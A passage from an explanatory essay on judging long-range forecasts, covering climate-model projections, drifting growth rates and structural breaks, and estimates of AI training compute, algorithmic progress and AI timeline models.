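Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming over time, meaning the 95 per cent range for the difference included zero. After the correction for forcing, the number rose to 14, because five more projections matched and one no longer did.

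Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection, with 1 for a perfect match and less than 0 for one worse than predicting no change:

| Projection | Score for warming over time | Score for warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
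| Hansen, 1988, scenario C (low emissions) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The correction clearly helped the projections with badly wrong forcings, and four more projections passed, but the models' average score was the same as for their raw forecasts. Some of the extra passes may come from wider error ranges, since the forcing that occurred is itself an estimate. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, writes that the largest uncertainty in that estimate is the effect of airborne particles.

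### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen's projection became famous when he presented it to the US Congress in 1988. Scenario B, which he described as perhaps the most plausible of his three, overstated the later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of what occurred, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases).

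Since 1.54 is 1.27 × 1.21, the forcing accounts for a little over half of the excess on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 21 per cent is model error, chance and measurement error. Part of it arises because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this lowers the measured trend by about 7 per cent, which would leave an excess of about 13 per cent. They judge that the remaining difference is within the observational uncertainty.

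Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of such evaluations, commented under Schmidt's post that the study had confirmed the already obvious point that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Scenarios A and B did run hot as forecasts of temperature. Pielke also wrote that there was no point in faulting Hansen for failing to predict emissions, and the two sides agree on that. Scenario B would have misled someone planning sea defences by 54 per cent, whatever the cause. The 13 to 21 per cent figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust the model's physics.

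After the correction, scenarios A and B pass but scenario C, from the same model, does not. In scenario C the forcing stops rising after 2000, but the temperature keeps rising for a time because the oceans respond slowly. Dividing the warming by a forcing that has stopped growing makes the model look too sensitive. Rerunning the model with the actual forcings, instead of using this shortcut, would have avoided the problem.

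### Errors that cancel

Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was the only one that passed before the correction but failed after it. His model warmed too much for a given forcing, but he also expected too little forcing, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Several other models of the 1970s had the same two faults. They left out the heat that the oceans absorb, which made the warming too fast, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. A check of temperatures alone would have ranked Mitchell's projection second of the 17.

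Errors can also cancel inside the model, and correcting the inputs does not expose these errors. A model with too much warming from clouds and too little from water vapour could have the right total response and pass both tests. To find such errors, the analyst has to check intermediate results, such as cloud cover or ocean temperature. A pension forecaster could likewise compare projected births, wages and retirements with the actual ones, instead of looking only at the balance.

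### How few outcomes there are

Seventeen projections are far fewer than 17 independent tests. Hansen's 1988 paper supplied three of them and an earlier paper of his supplied two. All were scored against the same planet over overlapping periods, so an unusually warm or cool decade would have helped or hurt many of them together. If n forecasts have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average error is as uncertain as that of

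n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With n = 17 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. The true correlation is unknown, but even a modest one removes most of the apparent sample.

Waiting for more outcomes is slow. By the time a 30-year forecast can be scored, forecasters have usually replaced the model behind it, as climate scientists have replaced all of these models. Scoring forecasts over shorter periods gives more outcomes, but chance events then cause most of the error. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main count because ten years of temperatures were too few to tell a good projection from a bad one. Most forecasts of AI progress have even shorter records.

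## Inputs whose growth rates change over time

The growth formula used so far, with yearly shocks and an unknown mean, assumes that the mean is constant. In *All Change!*, Hendry and Pretis call a series *stationary* if its mean and variance stay the same over time. A series is *non-stationary* if its mean, growth rate or variability changes, as with age at death in London. The average was about 45 in the 1860s and is close to 80 today. The spread has changed too, since some Victorians lived to twice the average age and nobody does now.

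The level of a growing input is non-stationary, and its growth rate often is too, although forecasters usually hope otherwise. British wage inflation, for example, was fairly stable for the 50 years before 1914, then varied widely for the next 50.

### Five kinds of change

A *random walk* such as the Lee–Carter mortality index has a non-stationary level, but its yearly changes keep the same mean and variance, so the earlier formula still applies.

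The mean growth rate may also jump, for instance from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Hendry and Pretis call such a jump a *location shift*, and list wars, discoveries and policy changes among its causes. Or the growth rate may drift, moving a little every year without returning to a fixed mean.

The volatility of a growth rate can change even when its mean does not. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) reports that the standard deviation of yearly growth in American GDP per person fell from 7.8 per cent in 1901–46 to 2.4 per cent in 1947–2014. A forecaster in 1946 who relied on the earlier figures would have given a 67 per cent range of 0.1 to 3.7 per cent for average growth over the next 46 years. With the later volatility, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 per cent. Growth averaged 2.1 per cent, which is inside both ranges, but the fall in volatility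 made the forecaster's range too wide.

Finally, some inputs cannot keep growing at their current rate. If spending on a technology is 1 per cent of GDP and grows 20 per cent a year faster than the economy, it will equal the whole of GDP in about 25 years. Its growth must slow before then, even if past data show no sign of it.

QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities* warns that if a model lets its coefficients drift but holds volatility constant, a change in volatility can appear as drift in the coefficients.

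### The variance from a drifting growth rate

Suppose the growth rate takes a random step each year, with a standard deviation of ω, and keeps it. The step in the first year changes growth in all T years of the forecast, so it moves the final log-level by T times its size. The second year's step counts T − 1 times, and the last year's counts once. If the steps are independent, their variances add up to

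ω²[T² + (T − 1)² + … + 1²] = ω²T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

which is about ω²T³/3 when T is large. Adding this to the terms for shocks and an unknown mean gives

Var(ln Y_T) = σ²T + τ²T² + ω²T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/6

where τ is now the uncertainty about today's growth rate. The table keeps the earlier values of σ = 2 and τ = 0.5 percentage points and adds a drift of ω = 0.2 points.

| Horizon (years) | Share from yearly shocks | Share from unknown mean | Share from drift | SD of ln Y without drift (points) | SD with drift (points) |
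|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 17% | 31% | 52% | 18.6 | 26.9 |
| 75 | 4% | 19% | 77% | 41.3 | 86.3 |

Drift is the smallest source of variance at ten years and by far the largest at 75, so variance shares measured at short horizons don't apply to long ones. Total variance can't be reliably extrapolated from short horizons either. A forecaster who knows the size of the shocks and the exact variance of ten-year errors, but attributes the rest of that variance to an unknown mean, would calculate a standard deviation of 51 points at 75 years instead of 86.

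About 70 per cent of the drift variance at 75 years comes from changes in the growth rate during the first 25 years, because early changes affect more years of growth. A forecaster who updates the growth rate as it changes can therefore remove much of this uncertainty, but someone who must commit money today can't wait for the updates.

Sudden jumps in the growth rate can add just as much variance. If the rate has a 1 in 25 chance each year of jumping by 1 point, with up and down equally likely, the variance of its yearly change is 1²/25 = 0.04. This equals ω² in the table, so the T³ term is the same. A 75-year record would contain about three such jumps, and a 25-year record has a 36 per cent chance of containing none.

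### Estimating drift from past data

A random drift of 0.2 points a year typically moves the growth rate by 0.2 × √10, or 0.63 points, in a decade. Yearly shocks of 2 points make a decade's average growth uncertain by 2/√10, also 0.63 points. The drift is therefore hard to distinguish from the shocks, and a 75-year record has only seven full decades to compare.

Maximum likelihood, the usual method of estimating ω, picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. Stock and Watson show in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* that when the true drift is small, this estimate is often exactly zero. How often depends on mω/σ, where m is the number of years of data. For 75 years and the values above, this ratio is 7.5. At that ratio, the estimate is zero in about 45 per cent of their simulated samples with one version of the method and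 about 21 per cent with a better one, and tests for a changing mean detect the drift only about half the time. With 15 years of data, more than many AI series have, even the better version gives zero more than half the time.

Their alternative runs a test for a changing mean and picks the ω for which the observed test result would be the median, so the estimate is too high as often as it is too low. For growth in American GDP per person from 1947 to 1995, six versions of this method gave a drift of between 0 and 0.13 points a quarter, or up to 0.26 points a year. The widest 90 per cent interval extended to 0.62 a quarter, or about 1.2 a year. At a horizon of 75 years, a yearly drift of 0.26 would add a standard deviation of about 98 points to the log-level, or a factor of 2.7. A drift at the top of the widest interval would add about 470 points, or a factor of 110. The data alone do not exclude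 the larger figure, though few economists would believe it.

The method is also easy to misapply. Buncic (2021) found that Holston, Laubach and Williams's well-known model of the natural rate of interest departed from Stock and Watson's procedure. This made its estimates of drift spuriously large, which exaggerated the downward trend in the natural rate.

Müller and Watson forecast the average growth rate over the next 10 to 75 years. They reduce each series to its mean and 12 measures of its slow swings, because year-to-year movements are an unreliable guide to averages over decades. They find that with 60 years of data, swings longer than about ten years almost entirely determine the uncertainty about average growth over the next 30 years, but 60 years contain only two complete swings of 30 years.

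They describe persistence with a number d. If d is 0, the effects of a shock to growth soon die out, and if d is 1, the growth rate is a random walk. For American GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well (a negative value means slow growth tends to be followed by a catch-up). The best-fitting value for inflation is 0.65. Much of the uncertainty in their 25-year forecasts comes from not knowing d.

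Persistence also determines whether a range for average growth narrows or widens with the horizon, because yearly shocks average out over time while drift accumulates. Müller and Watson's 67 per cent range for yearly growth in GDP per person narrows from 1.1–3.0 per cent over ten years to 1.5–2.4 per cent over 75. Their range for population growth, which is much more persistent, widens from 0.6–1.0 to 0.4–1.3 per cent. *Currency Risk in the Long Run* (Della Corte, Gao and colleagues) found in two centuries of bond data that the risk of holding foreign bonds rises with the horizon, mainly because of uncertainty about predicted future returns.

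### Breaks in the mean and persistent errors

A drifting growth rate gives a forecaster some time to adjust. After a sudden break, forecasts can miss in the same direction for years. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, build on earlier work by Clements and Hendry to explain why. In simplified form, their forecasting equation is

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

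where θ is the mean of the outcome y, z is an input with mean κ, β is the slope and ε is chance. If only β changes, the forecasts are still right on average, because z − κ averages zero, although individual errors get larger. But if θ changes to θ*, every forecast is wrong by θ* − θ on average until the forecaster revises θ. This happens even if the equation described the past perfectly. Leaving out a relevant input, by contrast, causes no systematic error as long as everything stays stationary.

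Forecasters can take a long time to revise θ. Suppose growth has averaged 2 per cent for 40 years and then falls to 1 per cent. A forecaster who averages the whole record will still predict 1.8 per cent ten years later. Timberlake, a software vendor, gives the British OBR's productivity forecasts and the European Central Bank's core inflation forecasts as examples of such persistent errors. On a chart, successive forecasts like these stick out from the actual path like a hedgehog's spines, each heading back towards the old trend.

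Hendry points out in *Seeing into the Future* that, in a stationary world, a model that includes the true causes will beat one that doesn't. After a break, a cruder method may do better. Castle and colleagues recommend methods such as *differencing*, which in its simplest form replaces the estimated mean with the latest observed growth rate. This removes the bias soon after the break but makes the forecasts noisier. With yearly shocks of 2 points, the standard error of a one-year forecast rises from about 2.0 to 2.8 points.

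Castle and colleagues compare this added error to an insurance premium. It is very large in a long-range forecast, because multiplying last year's growth by 75 turns a 2-point shock into a 150-point error. Differencing also reacts only to breaks that have already happened, and a 75-year forecast has to allow for future ones.

### What each remedy assumes

A forecaster can discard old data. If growth drifts, the average of the last m years misses today's rate for two reasons. The shocks contribute a variance of σ²/m, and the older years contribute roughly ω²m/3 because the rate has moved since then. The sum is smallest when m is √3 × σ/ω, which is 17 years for the values in the table, and today's rate is then uncertain by 0.67 points. Using all 75 years raises this to 1.02 points, worse than the 0.92 from using only the last five. (Since 0.67 is more than the 0.5 assumed in the table, drift's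 share at 75 years would fall from 77 to 67 per cent.)

The best window depends on ω, which is hard to estimate. Averaging the forecasts from windows of, say, 10, 20 and 40 years avoids relying on a single window. This approach assumes that some mixture of those periods resembles the future, and it doesn't widen the forecast range to allow for later changes.

A *prior*, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data, can supply that allowance. Suppose a forecaster considers drifts of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 points equally likely. At 75 years, drift then adds a standard deviation of 98 points, and four fifths of the variance comes from the 0.4-point drift. Replacing 0.4 with 0.6 raises the standard deviation to 138 points. The result depends mostly on the largest drifts in the prior, where the data provide the least guidance.

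Müller and Watson's ranges start from a prior that treats every value of d from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely. To rely less on this prior, they also widen the ranges until they would contain the outcome at least as often as stated for every persistence pattern in a broad family. For total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), the 67 per cent range for average growth over 75 years is 0.6 to 1.8 per cent a year before widening and −0.6 to 2.4 per cent after. Productivity at the end of the 75 years would be 2.5 times as high at the top of the original range as at the bottom, and 9.5 times as high in the widened range. Over ten years, the widening only lowers the bottom of the range from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent.

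Few economic series are long enough to test such ranges, so Müller and Watson tried them on daily American interest rates from 1954 to 2014, using 260 days of data to forecast the average of the next 130. The ranges were meant to contain the outcome 67 per cent of the time. Those calculated by assuming stationarity did so only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the range based on the prior and 65 per cent for the widened range. For stock returns, which are much less persistent, assuming stationarity did no harm. Both tests used forecasts covering only months, so they support the method but don't show that 75-year ranges for productivity are right.

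*Regime models* treat history as a series of periods, each with its own mean and volatility, and draw future periods at random. They assume that future regimes will resemble past ones, which is hard to judge from a record with only three or four regimes. The Social Security Trustees' warning about shifts missing from the fitted years applies to these models too. Forecast variance grows with T³ if each new regime's growth rate is a random step from the previous one, but it eventually grows only in proportion to T if the model draws every rate afresh from one fixed distribution.

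When forecasters have no good basis for assigning probabilities, they can report scenarios separately. Suppose an input grows at 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and this growth might last 30 years or stop after ten. The input would reach 403 times its present level in the first case and 7.4 times in the second. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 205, which is far from both results. Reporting each result separately, with its own range, avoids inventing those weights. This approach still assumes that the important scenarios have been identified, and an insurer that has to hold one amount of capital will still need to weigh them.

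### Growth limits and changing slopes

A *bounded growth curve* builds a limit into the model. In the common logistic version, an input y with a limit K grows at the rate

g(1 − y/K)

An input that follows a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 20 per cent still grows at 19.8 per cent when it reaches 1 per cent of its limit. Yearly shocks of 2 points easily hide this 0.2-point slowdown, so early data can't show whether the limit is 100 or 1,000 times today's level. The forecaster has to get the limit from physics, budgets or other outside evidence, and assume that growth slows as smoothly as the curve does.

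The limit also changes the forecast's sensitivity to its inputs. The table compares growth without a limit to a logistic curve that starts at 1 per cent of its limit with g at 20 per cent.

| Years ahead | Share of limit reached | Effect of raising g by 1 point, no limit | Effect of raising g by 1 point, with limit | Effect of a 10% higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | +11% | +10% | +0.5% |
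| 23 | 50% | +26% | +11% | +5% |
| 40 | 97% | +49% | +1% | +10% |

A ten-year forecast depends heavily on the growth rate and hardly at all on the limit, but by year 40 the reverse is true. An analyst who calculated the slopes at today's values would recommend studying the growth rate, even though that research would barely improve a 40-year forecast.

Slopes can also change without a physical limit. In the debt equation, the slope with respect to the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate increases by three quarters if debt rises from 100 to 175 per cent of GDP. In such cases the model contains the right equation, and the analyst only has to recalculate the slope along the projected path.

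A new regime can change the equation itself. Castle and colleagues quote the economist Lawrence Klein, who asked in 1947 whether a forecaster would use equations fitted to peacetime behaviour to predict employment in a war. Policy can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Hendry and Pretis warn that if a model represents an economy's non-stationarity poorly, a policy change such as a rise in interest rates can cause a location shift. The slope the central bank used to choose the rise may then no longer hold.

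## Compute growth and algorithmic progress as inputs

Many AI forecasts start from the growth of training compute and the rate of algorithmic progress. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a developer has five times as much compute as last year and needs only a third as much for the same result, its *effective compute* has grown 15-fold. Analysts can estimate training compute fairly directly, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

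### Training compute

Analysts usually estimate a language model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ operations. If a developer keeps the parameter and token counts secret, analysts can work from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

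The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 4x to 6x.

GPT-5 is an exception. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had found better methods of *post-training*, the stage after *pre-training*, in which a model is first trained on a large body of text. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer using the new methods could spend $20 million on pre-training and match a model made with the older methods and $200 million of pre-training. Post-training costs $2 million in both cases.

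These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so whether this input rose or fell depends on what the forecaster counts. The 5x trend also follows the models with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have produced models with 56 times as much. Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long".

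### What limits each source of growth

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 41, 33 and 27 per cent of the growth.

Run length may be the first source of compute growth to level off. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. A developer finishing a two-year run would be using a plan, and probably chips, two years out of date. Losing a third of the logarithmic growth would cut compute growth from 5x a year to about 2.9x, unless developers added chips faster. Over five years, compute would then grow about 210-fold instead of 3,100-fold.

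Chips improve in steps, as new designs arrive. Performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

Larger budgets pay for more chips and longer runs, so they are not a fourth factor to multiply by the other three. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 5.2x, close to the measured growth in compute. If a run cost $500 million in 2025, roughly Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, then at 3.5x a year its successor in 2030 would cost $260 billion, nearly 30 times OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute in 2025.

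Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. If the world's stock of AI computing power also grows 2.5x a year, training runs that grow 5x a year will need double the share of it each year. If a run used 1 per cent of a year's worldwide AI computing, its successor five years later would need 32 per cent.

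Power and buildings look less restrictive for now. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 per cent of full speed the site could repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice that capacity by January 2028. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, but developers can also spread a training run across several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

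Epoch AI thinks the trends in compute can continue through 2030, but OpenAI's spending plans suggest an earlier slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's projections into compute and finds that growth stays close to the historical rate until about 2028, then slows.

### Inferring algorithmic progress from scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from

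L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error in predicting text, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and the other letters constants. They replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A model from 2020 then behaves like a larger model from 2015 that trained on more text, and the fitted growth rates show how much larger.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates, from more than 200 evaluations between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. The 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of 1.5x to 64x with updated data.

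### Inferring it from benchmark scores

A single benchmark is soon too easy to separate new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

where k is the slope and b the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a recipe but differ in compute, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

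The range is 1x to 50x, mainly because k is so uncertain. If capability rises by r a year and compute grows by a factor g, the yearly algorithmic gain a is given by

ln a = r/k − ln g

The estimate of algorithmic progress used in the forecast is very uncertain because it depends on k, the uncertain slope of capability against log compute in the measuring model. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year while compute grew 4.5x a year. With a k of 0.168, the central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6x a year. A k of 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1, gives 22x, and a k of 0.20, the value for Llama 2, gives 3.5x.

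Any error in g also causes an error of the opposite sign in a. If compute had grown 9x a year, the central estimate of a would be 3x. A forecaster who draws the two past growth rates independently will sometimes combine high compute growth with high algorithmic progress, although that combination can't fit the record of capabilities at a given k.

### Progress at the frontier and catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that successively reached that level with the least compute. For 2023 to 2025, the median rate across levels is 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60×.

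| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | Compute needed for a fixed error in predicting text, pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) | Rise in algorithmic quality among the most capable models, converted into compute |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16x to 60x | Fall in the least compute that any model has used to reach a level, including post-training gains |

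These rates can differ. A developer trying to match last year's best model can use *distillation*, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but doesn't help anyone exceed the best model. Calculations of training compute also usually leave out the compute used for the large model, so the small one looks more efficient than it is.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. But in the same dataset, the least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score on one test fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry raised effective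 compute only 7.5-fold.

### Five years of growth

The table gives growth in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. It assumes that compute grows 5x a year for five years and uses three rates of frontier progress.

| Algorithmic gain a year | From compute | From algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 6x | 3.5 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 50x | 3.5 | 8.5 | 12.0 |

The forecast is equally sensitive to compute growth and algorithmic progress, since an extra 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in either adds 0.5 over five years. But algorithmic progress is much more uncertain. Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x a year for compute gives 3.0 to 3.9 orders of magnitude over five years, while a range of 1x to 50x a year for algorithms gives 0 to 8.5. If the compute range covers 90 per cent of the probability, the algorithmic range covers 95 per cent, and the two inputs are independent, algorithms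 account for over 98 per cent of the variance.

That share leaves out future changes in compute growth, because the 4x to 6x range describes past growth. If compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5x a year, it would add 2.0 orders of magnitude instead of 3.5.

Catch-up rates do not belong in this table, and even when used properly they can't be extrapolated far. Five years at 60x a year would cut the compute needed to match Grok 4 to about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or eleven minutes on one H100 at full speed. MIRI forecasts only one year ahead, at about 20x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 200x.

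### Why the inputs are hard to separate

Compute and algorithms improved together, so a statistical model can attribute the same gain to either. The 2024 scaling-law estimate also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led that study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI article. He still thinks total software progress is about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x, partly because different methods all give several-fold yearly gains.

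The term "algorithmic progress" can mislead too, because better data also reduces the compute a model needs. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025, much as two forecasters can run their models on each other's inputs. On a naive reading, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, but Patel and Han caution against that reading.

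Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic quality A improves at a rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is now the compute spent on experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so experiment compute growing 5x a year would produce algorithmic gains of about 4.6x a year.

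### Algorithms that need scale

Some innovations save more compute in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the measured progress this might explain. They first removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older design, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

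They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending those trends to the budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

- about 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7-fold from *Chinchilla rebalancing*, which trains smaller models on more data for the same compute
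- 2.6-fold from changes that work equally well at any scale

The first two depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. The 2024 scaling-law study implied a total gain of 22,000-fold, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that scale-independent changes amount to only about 9 per cent a year.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline algorithm. If developers keep building the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while its gain over a simpler Transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to zero progress. Even if developers remained equally inventive, the 63 per cent would fall to about 28 per cent if the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved, and to zero if compute stopped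 growing.

The experiments were small, and Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute and did not test data or post-training experimentally. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to how LSTMs scale. When they varied the difference in scaling by 25 per cent either way, however, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the explained gain.

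### If compute slows

A forecaster who treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent will underestimate the effect of a compute slowdown if algorithmic progress also requires compute. Suppose compute growth halves on a log scale, from 5x to 2.2x a year. The table gives effective compute growth over five years, in orders of magnitude. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, as in the simplest version of Whitfill's model.

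| Past algorithmic gain a year | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 6x | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 50x | 12.0 | 10.2 | 6.0 |

Treating the inputs as independent overstates effective compute after five years by a factor of 16 at a growth rate of 3x a year, and by a factor of 88 at 6x. This is like using CBO's productivity slope while holding interest rates fixed. If λ/β is 0.95, each unit of logarithmic compute growth adds 1.95 units of effective compute growth in the long run, almost twice as much as in the independent model.

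The link between experiments and algorithms is an assumption in that model, and Whitfill and colleagues do not test it. Their data on two families of AI models support only a fairly steady relationship between training compute and the length of task a model can complete. They estimate that counting researchers as a second input would reduce the slowdown in capability growth from 50 to about 45 per cent. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute.

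*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large models, but suggests this may be because developers expected more compute each year and so looked for algorithms that work at scale. If compute stayed limited, they might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical relationship between compute and algorithmic progress would then overstate the damage from a compute slowdown. Data from years of rapid compute growth can't show how far research would adapt, so a forecast of a slowdown needs results both with the two inputs linked and with them independent.

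## How AI timeline models respond to their inputs

To turn a forecast of effective compute into a date, you need a threshold for how much effective compute a given job requires. AI timeline models supply that threshold and divide the distance to it by the speed of growth, as in the earlier formula for a threshold date. They differ in where the threshold comes from and in how much of the growth they calculate rather than assume.

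### Four models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report treated compute as the main bottleneck in AI, which gave her something concrete to measure, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. Nobody knew how much compute *transformative AI* (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution) would need, so she made several guesses from biology. Some were based on the computing power of a human brain, and one, 10⁴⁵ operations, was based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She weighted the guesses, projected growth in spending, chips and algorithms along preset paths, and got a median date of about 2050.

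Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model replaced the single threshold with a gap. His best guess, in a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them. In the model, AI systems inside that gap do some of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress through the rest of it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the model's inputs.

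Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also calculates investment. Automation raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research, and these allow more automation. Compute growth, an input for Cotra, is therefore an output here. The user instead sets inputs such as the returns to research, the frictions that slow investment and the compute needed for full automation. An optional part of the model makes investors unsure how much compute automation will take. They would probably invest less as a result, which would slow automation, so a wider spread in one input can delay automation throughout the projection.

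The fourth model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), bases its threshold on tests of AI systems. METR, an organisation that runs such tests, measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. The model extrapolates the trend in time horizons to the horizon at which an AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff, a milestone called an Automated Coder. The threshold is the effective compute at that point. How fast AI approaches it depends on forecasts of compute and staff, and on a calculation of how much AI accelerates software research.

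| Model | Source of the threshold | Calculated inside the model | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Brains and evolution | Very little | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | As Cotra, spread over a range of tasks | Software and hardware progress | 2040 |
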